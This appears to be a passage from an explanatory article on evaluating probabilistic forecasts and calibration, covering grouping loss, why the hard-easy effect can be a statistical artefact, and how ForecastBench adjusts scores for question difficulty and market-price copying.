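A developer can add higher-order calibration to a finished model. The procedure groups held-out cases by the model's original prediction, collects k outcomes for each case, and uses the observed proportions in each group as the new prediction. By the paper's formula, about 1,000 cases per group, with two outcomes each, are enough to bring the error on a yes-or-no question below 0.1 with 95% confidence. With ten possible labels and ten outcomes per case, the number needed rises to nearly 13 million cases per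 group.

Ahdritz and colleagues tried this procedure on CIFAR-10H. Their estimates of randomness improved as k increased, with a clear benefit beyond k = 2. The images with the highest share of model ignorance mostly showed objects that people found easy to identify despite odd angles or tight crops. Those with the highest share of randomness were mostly blurry or ambiguous, but a few looked clear enough and had still divided the annotators, such as one of a cat in someone's arms.

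### What single outcomes can still show

Most test sets have only one outcome per question. They can still prove that a model has some grouping loss. The method of Perez-Lebel and colleagues, which compares accuracy between regions of similar inputs, relies on the law of total variance:

grouping loss = variance of Q between regions + average variance of Q within regions

Single outcomes are enough to estimate the first term, because it needs only the outcome frequency in each region. In world A, dividing the matches by the true strength of the home side gives a first term of 0.16, the full amount. If the measure of strength puts a quarter of the matches in the wrong region, the frequencies are 70% and 30%, and the first term is only 0.04. If the matches are divided by day of the week, the first term is zero.

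Without three corrections, the estimate of grouping loss can be too high. The regions come from a decision tree that splits the data where outcomes differ, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues build the tree on one half of the data and measure the frequencies on the other. They also subtract the differences that chance produces in small regions. Without this step, two regions of ten matches each in world B would show an average grouping loss of 0.0125, when the true value is zero. Finally, they correct for bins that mix different stated probabilities. If a perfect forecaster's probabilities are spread evenly from 50% to 100%, putting them all in one bin creates a false grouping loss of about 0.02.

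There is no matching upper bound. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest looking for one in future work, because it would identify models that have no grouping loss. But without further assumptions, single outcomes cannot rule out world C, where every result is settled in advance and all the uncertainty comes from the model's ignorance. For a calibrated forecast of 50%, the grouping loss could therefore be anything from the lower bound up to 0.25.

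Researchers who want a single number have to make further assumptions. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado suggest using the predictions of a powerful reference model in place of Q. This treats anything the reference model fails to predict as randomness, so the accuracy of the result depends on the quality of that model. It is safer to use the reference model's Brier score on new data as an upper limit on the irreducible loss, since no predictor can do better than Q on average.

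Nearest-neighbor methods assume instead that similar inputs have similar true probabilities. Each case and its closest neighbor then act as a pair of repeated outcomes. If a proportion r of these pairs disagree, the Bayes error lies between

(1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2 and r

In world A, 18% of the pairs disagree, so the Bayes error is between 10% and 18%. The true value is 10% in world A and 18% in world D, which has the same disagreement rate. In world B, the lower and upper limits on the Bayes error are both 50%.

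These estimates depend on how quickly the true probability changes from one input to the next. Bengs and colleagues point out that nearest-neighbor methods and decision trees assume it is constant within a region, as if every outcome there were a toss of the same coin. Barber warns that the usual accuracy guarantees don't hold if the true probability doesn't vary smoothly. Even when it does, the guarantees weaken rapidly as the number of features grows. If the true probability can't change faster than some fixed rate, the typical error is proportional to n^(−1/(2 + d)), where n is the number of cases and d is the number of features. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data with 2 features and about 4 million times as much with 20.

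Text is a difficult case for this assumption. "Will the home side win?" and "Will the home side fail to win?" are nearly identical in wording but always have opposite answers. A method that treats them as neighbors will wrongly count the difference between their answers as randomness. The same error can occur with factual questions about two similar-looking Swahili words, even though neither answer involves any chance.

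### Where repeated outcomes exist

Many annotators can label the same image or compare the same two chatbot replies. Ahdritz and colleagues give the example of an X-ray that might show a bone in need of a cast. If a model assigns a 50% chance that a cast is needed to each scan in a group, second opinions from independent doctors can show whether the scans are ambiguous or the model just can't read them. Doctors will often disagree about ambiguous scans but agree on clear ones.

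Such labels record what people say, so Q is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator gives a particular answer. Q is the right target for a model that predicts human judgments. On a question of fact, however, annotators may disagree only because they don't know the answer. For example, half of them might think that "kichwa" means tail when it means head.

Simulations such as *ProbabilityBench* can produce as many outcomes as a researcher wants. But an election happens once, and Ahdritz and colleagues note that a health outcome happens only once per patient. Researchers can create repeats by describing cases in less detail, for instance by treating all patients with the same diagnosis and age group as one case. Q then refers to those two facts alone, so the test is fair only if the model sees nothing else about the patient.

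Sampling a language model many times doesn't separate randomness from ignorance, because the samples come from the model's distribution and not from the world's. If a model gives the home side a 50% chance in every match, two of its sampled predictions for the same match will agree half the time, whether the results are random or the model doesn't know enough to predict them. The method of Johnson and colleagues avoids this problem because both answers in each training pair come from the real source. After training, the model can check one of its own answers by treating it as the first of a pair, but only because it has learned from real pairs how much one answer helps predict the next.

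## Why can sorting questions by difficulty mislead?

In the hard-easy effect, overconfidence is greatest on hard questions and turns into underconfidence on easy ones. Psychologists have reported it in people since the 1970s, and several recent studies report it in language models. The effect can be a real fault, but it also appears in a perfectly calibrated forecaster's results if researchers judge which questions were hard by which answers turned out wrong.

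Suppose the home side has a 70% chance in each of 100 football matches. A forecaster says 70% every time, and the home side wins 70 of the matches. Nobody could have made better forecasts. A researcher then labels the 30 misses "hard" and the other 70 matches "easy":

| Group | Matches | Average forecast | Home wins | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" | 30 | 70% | 0% | +70 points |
| "Easy" | 70 | 70% | 100% | −30 points |
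| All | 100 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The researcher has found a very large hard-easy effect even though the forecaster has no faults and every match was equally hard to predict, because the difficulty labels only restate the results.

Using several attempts per question reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the teams could replay each match ten times under the same conditions, the home side's share of wins would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.145. The home side would win five or fewer replays in about 15% of the matches, and the forecaster would look 24 points overconfident on these. It would win nine or ten in another 15%, and the forecaster would look 22 points underconfident on those. Even with 100 replays, the standard deviation would be 0.046.

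Repeated attempts by a language model are less useful for estimating a problem's difficulty if they are not independent. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 models a set of graduate economics problems five times each. Models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, and five copies of one mistake provide little more evidence of difficulty than one.

A forecaster who can't tell hard matches from easy ones deserves blame only if someone could have labelled the matches by difficulty before the results were known. For example, in world A of the earlier sections, where home sides have either a 90% or a 10% chance of winning, a researcher who sorts the matches by the strength of the home side finds real grouping loss in constant forecasts of 50%.

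### Why almost every test shows the effect

Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, worked out how general the problem is. Suppose a judge takes several tests. For each test, d is the proportion of correct answers and f is the average confidence, so overconfidence is f − d. A hard-easy effect means that overconfidence tends to fall as accuracy rises, which makes this covariance negative:

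Cov(d, f − d) = Cov(d, f) − Var(d)

Accuracy (d) appears in both of the quantities being compared, d and f − d. A lucky guess raises d and lowers f − d by the same amount, so luck alone pushes their covariance below zero. The covariance is certain to be negative if confidence (f) varies less from test to test than accuracy does. It is also negative if confidence has nothing to do with the questions, as in Merkle's example of a student who rushes through a 45-minute experiment in three minutes, because Cov(d, f) is then zero.

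Merkle then models a more realistic judge, who has a perfectly calibrated private probability t of being right on each question but reports it with a random error of variance σ². For tests of K questions from the same pool, the variances are

Var(d) = (Var(t) + E[t(1 − t)]) / K

Var(f) = (Var(t) + σ²) / K

Confidence therefore varies less than accuracy whenever

σ² < E[t(1 − t)]

The right-hand side has the same form as the irreducible loss, and it measures how much luck remains in each answer for someone whose private probabilities are correct. It equals 0.167 if t is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Merkle also tried a pool in which people know many of the answers and guess many others, which lowers it to 0.145. Both values are well above the estimates of σ² from experiments with people, which range from 0.015 to 0.03. In simulations of many kinds of test, the effect appeared in all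 but 146 of 353,495 datasets, and those exceptions all came from extreme tests on which the judge was certain of nearly every answer.

A perfect judge, with σ² = 0, meets the condition easily. In fact the condition is stricter than it needs to be. The reporting error is unrelated to which answers are right, so it doesn't change the covariance of d and f, and in this model

Cov(d, f − d) = −E[t(1 − t)] / K

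however large σ² is. The artefact is therefore strongest when a researcher sorts single questions (K = 1), and it is a thousand times weaker in a comparison of sets of 1,000 questions each.

Merkle concludes that how good a judge is cannot be judged from the mere presence of a hard-easy effect. An effect much larger than chance would produce can still be informative.

### What remained in the human data

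*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) examined why studies that sorted people's judgments by objective probability generally found underconfidence, while calibration studies, which sort by stated probability, tended to find overconfidence. Random error in the judgments can produce both patterns.

Suppose half of home teams have a 60% chance of winning and the other half have an 80% chance. A forecaster knows each team's chance but reports it as 10 points too high or too low, at random. The average report for each group is correct. But whenever the forecaster says 90%, the true chance is 80%, and whenever the forecaster says 50%, the true chance is 60%. Sorting by report therefore makes the forecasts look too extreme, although the forecaster has no tendency to exaggerate. When the true chance is near 0% or 100%, errors can only move the report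 toward the middle, so sorting by true chance makes the same forecaster look too cautious.

Harvey (1997) objected that supporters of this account seemed to use "overconfidence" for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. The objection has some merit, because noisy reports do mislead the people who rely on them. In the example, they add a calibration loss of 0.005.

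Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, measured how much of the hard-easy effect remains after correcting for such problems. They reviewed 130 sets of results from two-choice general knowledge tests and applied two corrections to a subset from their own laboratory. The first adjusted for the limits of the confidence scale. Confidence on a two-choice question runs from 50% to 100%, so random errors push it up on the hardest tests and down on the easiest. The second, taken from Klayman and colleagues, split each dataset in half and used one half to measure difficulty and the other to measure overconfidence, so that the same lucky guesses could not affect both measurements.

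| Correction | Change in overconfidence per 1-point rise in accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | −0.63 |
| Ends of the scale | −0.41 |
| Split samples | −0.42 |
| Both | −0.20 |

The last figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though its margin of error (±0.27) is wide enough to include a moderate effect. Juslin and colleagues also warn that errors may accumulate when one correction is applied on top of another. When they sorted the full collection by average confidence instead of accuracy, they found no reliable slope.

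Their review also found that overconfidence varied with how the questions were chosen. In the 95 sets without documented random sampling, people were 73% confident and 64% correct. In the 35 sets that drew questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world, people were again 73% confident but 72% correct. Among hard tests with the same accuracy, about 65%, overconfidence was still 10 points for the selected questions and 5 points for the random ones. The proposed explanation is that question writers like surprising facts, for which a normally reliable clue leads to the wrong answer. Choosing such facts in effect sorts the questions by outcome before anyone takes the test.

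### The forecaster's dilemma

The same mistake occurs with forecasts of quantities such as rainfall or economic growth. People tend to evaluate these forecasts only after something extreme has happened. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) point out that always predicting calamity then becomes a worthwhile strategy.

The simulation generated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable signal with a variance of 1/3 and unpredictable noise with a variance of 2/3. The perfect forecaster states the signal. A deliberately bad forecaster knows the signal too but always adds 2.5 to it. The last column covers only outcomes above 1.64, roughly the largest 5%.

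| Forecast | Mean squared error, all outcomes | Mean squared error, largest outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| The signal (perfect) | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always the long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| The signal plus 2.5 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The bad forecaster's error is ten times as large overall but the smallest of the three on the largest outcomes. A very large outcome usually combines a fairly high signal with a lot of luck. When the outcome is 2, for example, the signal averages only 0.67, so the perfect forecast is 1.33 too low on average, while the biased one is 1.17 too high.

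*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) gives the example of a supermarket that forecasts how many of each product it will sell in a day. Every forecast is above zero, so every product that sold nothing looks over-forecast, no matter how good the forecasts were. Products with unusually high sales will mostly look under-forecast.

Both papers recommend grouping cases by forecast, not by outcome. When a perfect forecaster in world A says 90%, the home side wins 90% of the time. But among the matches the home side won, the average forecast is 82% and the win rate is necessarily 100%, so the forecaster looks 18 points too cautious. Grouping by anything else known when the forecast was made is equally safe. For people who care most about extreme events, Lerch and colleagues discuss weighted proper scoring rules, which emphasize part of the range of outcomes without discarding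 the other cases.

### How studies of language models define difficulty

In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave three models science questions in batches of ten and asked each model how many it would get right. They considered difficulty in two ways, by education level and by the model's actual accuracy.

Accuracy is the risky choice. In a batch of ten questions, chance alone can give accuracy a standard deviation of up to 16 points, so a line fitted to individual batches would have the artefact built in. Pooling 100 questions reduces this to 5 points at most. Education level avoids the problem because it was fixed before any model answered. The figures for GPT-4o, averaged equally over physics, chemistry and biology, are:

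| Level | Accuracy | Overconfidence, estimating while answering | Overconfidence, estimating without answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 83% | 10 points | 9 points |
| College | 74% | 15 points | 13 points |
| Expert | 46% | 27 points | 12 points |

(The accuracy column is for the prompt that asked for answers and an estimate together; the other prompt gave nearly the same accuracy.)

The rise from 10 to 27 points is too large and consistent to be luck in the marking. But it is only half of a hard-easy effect, because GPT-4o was not underconfident at any level. The expert questions also come from a different dataset, so the way their writers chose them may contribute to the rise. The rise from college to expert level disappears when the model estimates its score without answering, a method that Xu and colleagues call Answer-Free Confidence Estimation. Much of the effect therefore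 depends on how researchers ask the model for its confidence.

Education levels describe what is hard for people, which may not match what is hard for a model. Under one prompt, Claude 3 Sonnet got 52% of the college physics questions right and 49% of the high school ones. Sorting by a poor label like this can hide a hard-easy effect, but luck in the model's results doesn't affect which group a question goes into.

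Selection by failure is a more serious concern for benchmarks built to be difficult. OpenAI collected the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual answers, adversarially against GPT-4's responses. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 87% confident and 31% correct on 100 of these questions, but 77% confident and 74% correct on 100 questions from NaturalQuestions, a set of real search queries. Some of the difference could come from choosing questions that a related model had failed. But when GPT-4o estimated its SimpleQA score without answering the questions, it predicted 25% and got 36%. The questions must therefore have contained signs of their difficulty that the model didn't use when it stated 87% confidence.

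*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven models across several question sets. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models tended to be overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right, and underconfident on easier science and reading questions. The researchers chose the sets in advance but ranked them by accuracy afterwards. The artefact from this ranking should be small, because even in the smallest set, with 86 usable questions, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy due to chance is only about 5 points. A greater problem is that the sets also differ in subject and format. To rule this out, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which uses life tables to fix each question's difficulty in advance, and the pattern of overconfidence on hard questions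 and underconfidence on easy ones persisted.

Sorting models by accuracy raises the same issue as sorting questions. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models on 37 programming languages and reports that weaker models overestimate themselves, while stronger ones are better calibrated or even underconfident. This resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, the claim that the least competent people overestimate themselves the most. But if all six models had stated 75% confidence on every answer, the weakest would still have been the most overconfident. With enough questions, that overconfidence would not be due to luck, and users would have good reason to trust the weakest model less. The pattern shows that confidence varies less between models than accuracy does, but it is not evidence that incompetence causes overconfidence.

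*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) also reports a Dunning–Kruger effect, but sorts answers by stated confidence, as the rule requires. The models' overconfidence grew as their confidence fell. Random error in stated confidence would tend to produce the opposite pattern. Some low values are low by accident, so accuracy in that group should be higher than stated, as with the forecaster above who said 50% when the true chance was 60%. The objection therefore does not undermine this finding, though "Dunning–Kruger effect" may not be the right name for it.

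Akimitsu's experiment controls difficulty most cleanly, because it presents the same problem with and without a red herring, an irrelevant passage that leaves the answer unchanged. The passage lowered the chance of a correct answer by 12.3 percentage points, yet the models rated the altered problems as easier. Luck in the marking can't explain this, because Akimitsu decided which versions contained the passage. The result also counts against measuring difficulty by a model's own ratings, which don't depend on the marking but moved in the wrong direction here.

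### Which remedies work?

A remedy's success depends on where the luck comes from. Suppose a model states 70% confidence on every question. The luck may lie in its own sampling, so that on each question 70% of its sampled answers are right. Or it may lie in the outcome, as when the model predicts a home win in every match and 70% of the matches end that way. The table shows how overconfident this calibrated model would look on the "hard" questions in a large test:

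| How the researcher measures difficulty | Luck in the model's sampling | Luck in the outcome or label |
|---|---|---|
| The result that is being scored | 70 points | 70 points |
| A label fixed in advance | 0 | 0 |
| Results on other questions about the same topic | 0 | 0 |
| Another attempt by the same model at the same question | 0 | 70 points |
| Other models' results on the same question | 0 | 70 points |

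A label fixed in advance always works, provided that it is related to difficulty. Human labels only roughly indicate which problems are hard for models. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found correlations of 0.35 and 0.54, on two sets of mathematics problems, between human difficulty ratings and the share of eight language models that failed each problem.

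The split-sample method of Klayman and colleagues uses other questions on the same topic to estimate difficulty. It can show that a model is more overconfident about chemistry than about biology, but it can't identify individual hard questions. It also requires luck in one half of the sample to be independent of luck in the other, which it isn't if both halves contain questions about the same election.

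Taking difficulty from other models has the advantage of giving every question its own value. Bao and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty for one model by how many of the other models failed it, which removes the luck in the model's own sampling. They then reworded each problem in seven ways and found that models changed their answers more often on problems that other models failed, with average correlations of 0.56 and 0.53. Among problems that the model had answered correctly, the correlations were 0.55 and 0.42. The artefact does not affect these results, because the study compares difficulty with the consistency of answers rather than with confidence minus accuracy. Random mistakes in the answer key would weaken such a correlation, not create one.

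Sorting questions by other models' results can make well-calibrated models look overconfident on the hardest questions when the randomness comes from something all the models share. Suppose 5% of the labels in a yes-or-no test are wrong at random, and every model knows every true answer but states 95% confidence to allow for the bad labels. All the models are marked wrong on the same 5% of questions. Sorting then makes each one look 95 points overconfident on those questions and 5 points underconfident on the rest. Adding more models would not fix this, because they would be scored against the same labels.

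A question that nearly everyone gets wrong is therefore not necessarily hard. In Akimitsu's benchmark, the models got one problem right on only 0.3% of attempts, even without the red herring. Akimitsu checked the answer to every problem, so this one is probably just hard, but in a less careful test the answer key might be wrong. In forecasting, when an underdog wins, every forecaster who backed the favorite does badly, which makes an ordinary match look difficult. Leaderboards that adjust scores for difficulty have to account for this.

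Models can also share misconceptions. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks. On factual questions, a single difficulty scale shared by all the models accounted for most of the variation in their confidence, and the models differed mainly in how readily they said yes. One model's self-assessment matched another model's performance about as well as it matched its own.

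Suppose a test asks for the capitals of 100 obscure regions, and in 70 of them the capital is the largest town. Models that know only the largest towns will name those, state 70% confidence and all fail on the same 30 regions. Sorting the questions by other models' failures again gives a gap of 70 points. This time the answers are fixed, so the errors come from ignorance, which shows up as grouping loss. But the models are calibrated, and they have no way to tell from what they know that those 30 questions are harder than the others.

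When the randomness is in the labels, a researcher can solve the problem by getting a second independent label for each question, then using one label to decide which questions are hard and the other to score the answers. In the example with 5% wrong labels, the models would all "fail" some questions under the first set of labels but have their usual 95% accuracy on those questions under the second, and the apparent overconfidence would disappear.

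## Do difficulty-adjusted forecasting scores remove luck?

A forecaster who answers easy questions gets a better Brier score than an equally good one who answers hard questions. ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with people, corrects for this by subtracting each question's difficulty from the score. It measures difficulty after the event, by how badly a market or other forecasters did. The previous section showed that sorting questions by such a measure creates false findings. Subtracting it works better because this removes the luck that a forecaster shares with the market, although it doesn't remove the luck that comes from disagreeing with the market.

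### How ForecastBench adjusts a score

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs ForecastBench, which issues 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are market questions from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from data such as share prices and counts of riots. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, answered one set of questions in July 2024, while newer models answer newer questions. As Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, plain Brier scores can't rank forecasters fairly when they answer different questions.

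For a market question, the adjusted score is

(S − Y)² − (m − Y)²

where S is the stated probability, Y is the outcome and m is the market price on the day forecasts are due. A negative score means that the forecaster beat the market.

Dataset questions have no market price, so ForecastBench fits a model to everyone's scores:

Brier score = overall average + forecaster effect + question effect + remaining error

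The question effect is high when forecasters did worse on a question than they usually do. Fitting all the effects together prevents a question from looking hard just because mostly weak forecasters answered it.

These rules apply to the main leaderboard, where entrants may use search and other tools. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined the public code and data and found that a second leaderboard, for models without such tools, uses fitted question effects for market questions too. FRI told Dominus that it plans to retire the second leaderboard.

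To publish the result, ForecastBench adds back the average difficulty of all market questions, C, and converts the sum to a "Brier Index":

index = (1 − √(adjusted score + C)) × 100

In August 2026, C was 0.0769. The superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions was −0.0173, which gives an index of 75.6. A system from Cassi AI scored −0.0220, which gives 76.6. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) introduced the index because people find squared errors hard to interpret. The paper first called the index strictly proper, but Kučinskas and colleagues later corrected this. For a single unadjusted forecast, the index depends on |S − Y|, the distance between the forecast and the outcome, so it rewards exaggerated forecasts.

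### Why subtracting the market's score works

Suppose the market gives an event a 90% chance. The question's difficulty is 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, although the question was the same beforehand. If 90% was the right probability, the higher figure reflects bad luck, and a forecaster who knew that probability would also have scored 0.81.

The adjustment works because the same luck affects both scores. The irreducible loss, Q(1 − Q), is part of the expected score of both the forecaster and the market, so subtracting one from the other removes it:

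expected adjusted score = (S − Q)² − (m − Q)²

If the market price is right, only (S − Q)² remains, which is the forecaster's ignorance. For a forecaster who says 80% when the market correctly says 90%:

| Outcome | Chance | Forecaster's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 90% | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Event doesn't happen | 10% | 0.64 | 0.81 | −0.17 |
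| Average | | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The average of 0.01 is the squared error in the forecaster's probability. But the score on any single question still depends on luck, and the forecaster appears to beat a perfect market one time in ten.

If S is the forecast and m is the market price, the outcome changes a plain Brier score by |1 − 2S| and an adjusted score by 2|S − m|. In the example, the adjustment reduces this swing from 0.6 to 0.2. It reduces the effect of luck when the forecast is closer to the market price than to 50%, and increases it when the forecast is closer to 50%. For example, someone who always forecasts 50% gets a plain score of 0.25 whatever happens, but if the market is at 90%, their adjusted score is 0.24 if the event happens and −0.56 if it doesn't.

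Dominus reports that FRI tested the method in simulations, where the true ranking of forecasters is known. Rankings by the adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking, compared with 0.64 for rankings by the plain Brier score.

When everyone answers the same questions, the adjustment doesn't change the rankings, because it subtracts the same total from each forecaster's score. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from a group that also develops forecasting systems, confirmed this on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Forecasters who answer the same questions can be compared without a market price, so FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tests each new version of its system on the same questions as the old one.

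### When the market is wrong

If the true probability is 70% and the market's forecast is 90%, a perfect forecaster's expected adjusted score is −0.04. If the market's forecast were also 70%, the expected score would be 0. Two perfect forecasters can therefore have different expected scores if one is compared with less accurate markets.

Small errors in market prices matter at the top of the leaderboard. Cassi leads the superforecasters by 0.0047 on market questions, but they answered different questions. If the markets' mean squared error, (m − Q)², was 0.0047 higher on Cassi's questions, the lead would reflect worse prices rather than better forecasts. This would happen if prices were typically off by 7 percentage points on Cassi's questions and exactly right on the superforecasters' questions.

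Some evidence exists on how accurate markets are, but none of it settles this question. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of about one million questions and contracts, crowd forecasts generally matched event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Even in a calibrated market, individual prices can be wrong because of grouping loss.

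People can sometimes do better than a market. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.086 for its superforecasters and 0.101 for the market on 16 races, assuming Democrats win the still undecided Alaska race. Good Judgment sells superforecasts. The races were also not independent, since a forecaster who leaned toward the Democrats everywhere would have gained in several of them.

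The market may also have newer information than the model. ForecastBench shows forecasters a price from ten days before the due date but scores them against the price on the due date. On 3,175 questions where Dominus had both prices, the older one had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. A model that can't search but makes the best possible use of the older price would therefore score about 0.008 worse than the market, and this difference would look like ignorance.

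Adjusting scores by a perfect market's prices still wouldn't make different sets of questions equivalent, because some leave more room for ignorance than others. Someone who always says 50% has an expected adjusted score of 0 if the correct price is 50%, and 0.20 if it is 95%. Dominus checked for this effect by grouping questions by how far the price was from 50%, which is safe because the price was available beforehand. The average forecaster did best relative to the market where the market was least certain. The most and least favorable groups differed by 0.035, twice the superforecasters' lead over the market. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was only 0.013. Reweighting the questions to match the superforecasters' mix changed the expected score by 0.0006, so the mix of questions doesn't explain their result.

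### Copying the market price

A forecaster who submits the due-date price gets an adjusted score of exactly zero on every question, with no luck involved. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, then the best model on market questions, did something similar with the older prices in its prompts. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, and it gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

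Copying the older price would have earned an index of 70.93 in August 2026. Dominus calls this the copier line and found 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries at or below it. FRI's own test models had a median index of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would typically have scored higher by copying the price unchanged. Dominus notes that a good forecaster could reach the same number independently, so a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying.

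If a model is given the market price, repeating it is a sensible use of that information and leaves little ignorance, so the adjusted score is reasonable for copiers. But it doesn't show what the model could work out on its own. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recommends measuring a model's advantage over the crowd, so that copying scores zero. ForecastBench's adjusted score does this, but the published index doesn't show which value corresponds to zero advantage. Dominus recommends marking the copier's score with a line on the leaderboard.

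*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* instead measures how much information a forecast adds to the market price. It compares the log score of predictions based on the price alone with the log score of predictions based on both the price and the forecast. Across 25 rounds, models improved the log score by about 0.001, with no upward trend since 2024. Superforecasters improved it by about 0.09 in the one round with human forecasts. The figure for models comes from FRI's standard test runs. Outside entries with research tools did somewhat better, but the preprint describes that evidence as fragile.

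### The luck of disagreeing with the market

Bold forecasts can win by chance even after the adjustment. Suppose 50 questions all depend on one election, which the market correctly rates as 50-50. A model answers 0% or 100% on every question, as if one candidate were certain to win. If that candidate wins, the model's adjusted score is −0.25 on every question, which would easily top the leaderboard. If the candidate loses, its score is 0.75. The model therefore has a poor expected score of 0.25 but a 50% chance of ranking first.

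Paleka and colleagues warn that benchmarks can reward this kind of gamble, though they don't know whether language models make such bets. Multiple entries make the gamble easier, since a team could submit one version betting on each candidate and be sure that one does well. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* lists multiple AI attempts among the objections to the benchmark.

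Dominus tested 527 entries against the market price, and 442 were significantly worse. After a correction for the number of tests, none was significantly better. Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did beat the market when tested individually. Dominus considers those results meaningful because other people had singled out both before the analysis.

### Comparing people and models on different questions

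In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that Cassi's system had overtaken the superforecasters on market questions, but described the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. A test of equal accuracy between the two gave p = 0.41.

Only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved, while some AI entries have more than 3,000. The 95% intervals for Cassi's and the superforecasters' scores are each about 0.034 wide, seven times the gap between the two scores.

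On dataset questions, the comparison depends on a chain of other models. Suppose superforecasters beat model B by 0.03 in 2024, and model C beats B by 0.04 in 2026. The fitted effects put C ahead of the superforecasters by 0.01, although they never answered the same question. But if B's forecasts had become 0.02 worse because its knowledge was out of date, C would really be 0.01 behind. ForecastBench limits this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once more than a year has passed since their training data ended.

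In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, Good Judgment objected in April that the comparison is partly extrapolated and that the superforecasters had worked under severe time pressure and not in teams. It also calculated from Brier scores of 0.059 and 0.039 that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. That percentage depends on C, much as a skill score depends on its reference forecast. With August's value of C, the same adjusted scores would give 0.079 and 0.060, making the AI's error about a third larger. C rose by 37% between April and August, which lowered the superforecasters' index from 80.3 to 75.6 even though their forecasts and adjusted score had not changed.

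After FRI's announcement, Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* added that FRI was comparing improving AI systems with human performance from 2024, and had not addressed copying. FRI had acknowledged that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Good Judgment replied that if FRI repeated the same design, the new human baseline would also become outdated. In November, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI equals or beats the best human forecasters.

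A head-to-head contest gives similar results without this extrapolation. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935).

### Item response theory

Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates ability and question difficulty together. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Laplace-PSN-IRT*, applies a version with four properties for each question:

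P(correct) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The guessing rate, c, is the chance of success for a very weak model, and the ceiling, d, is the chance of success for a very strong one.

Random and mislabeled questions can look quite different from ordinary ones. For yes-or-no questions, typical patterns would be:

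| Question | Weak models marked right | Strong models marked right | How it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 95% | Positive discrimination |
| Coin toss, each model guesses separately | 50% | 50% | No discrimination |
| Match where every model picked the favorite, which lost | 0% | 0% | Extremely difficult |
| Ordinary, but with the wrong answer in the key | 45% | 5% | Negative discrimination |

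The favorite's loss is an example of the underdog problem from the previous section, and here it distorts the estimate of b. If the favorite had won, the same question would have looked extremely easy.

A wrong answer key is easier to spot, because strong models do worse than weak ones on that question. But many versions of the method allow only positive discrimination, so the mislabeled question tends to look like one with almost no discrimination or a low ceiling, and is harder to tell apart from a random one. Someone still has to check the suspicious questions by hand.

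Item response estimates are also uncertain. Mandujano Reyes compared 12 models on 29,309 benchmark questions and could confidently rank only 2 of the 66 pairs. With that many independent questions, chance would change a model's plain accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, so much of the uncertainty may come from the method's approximations.

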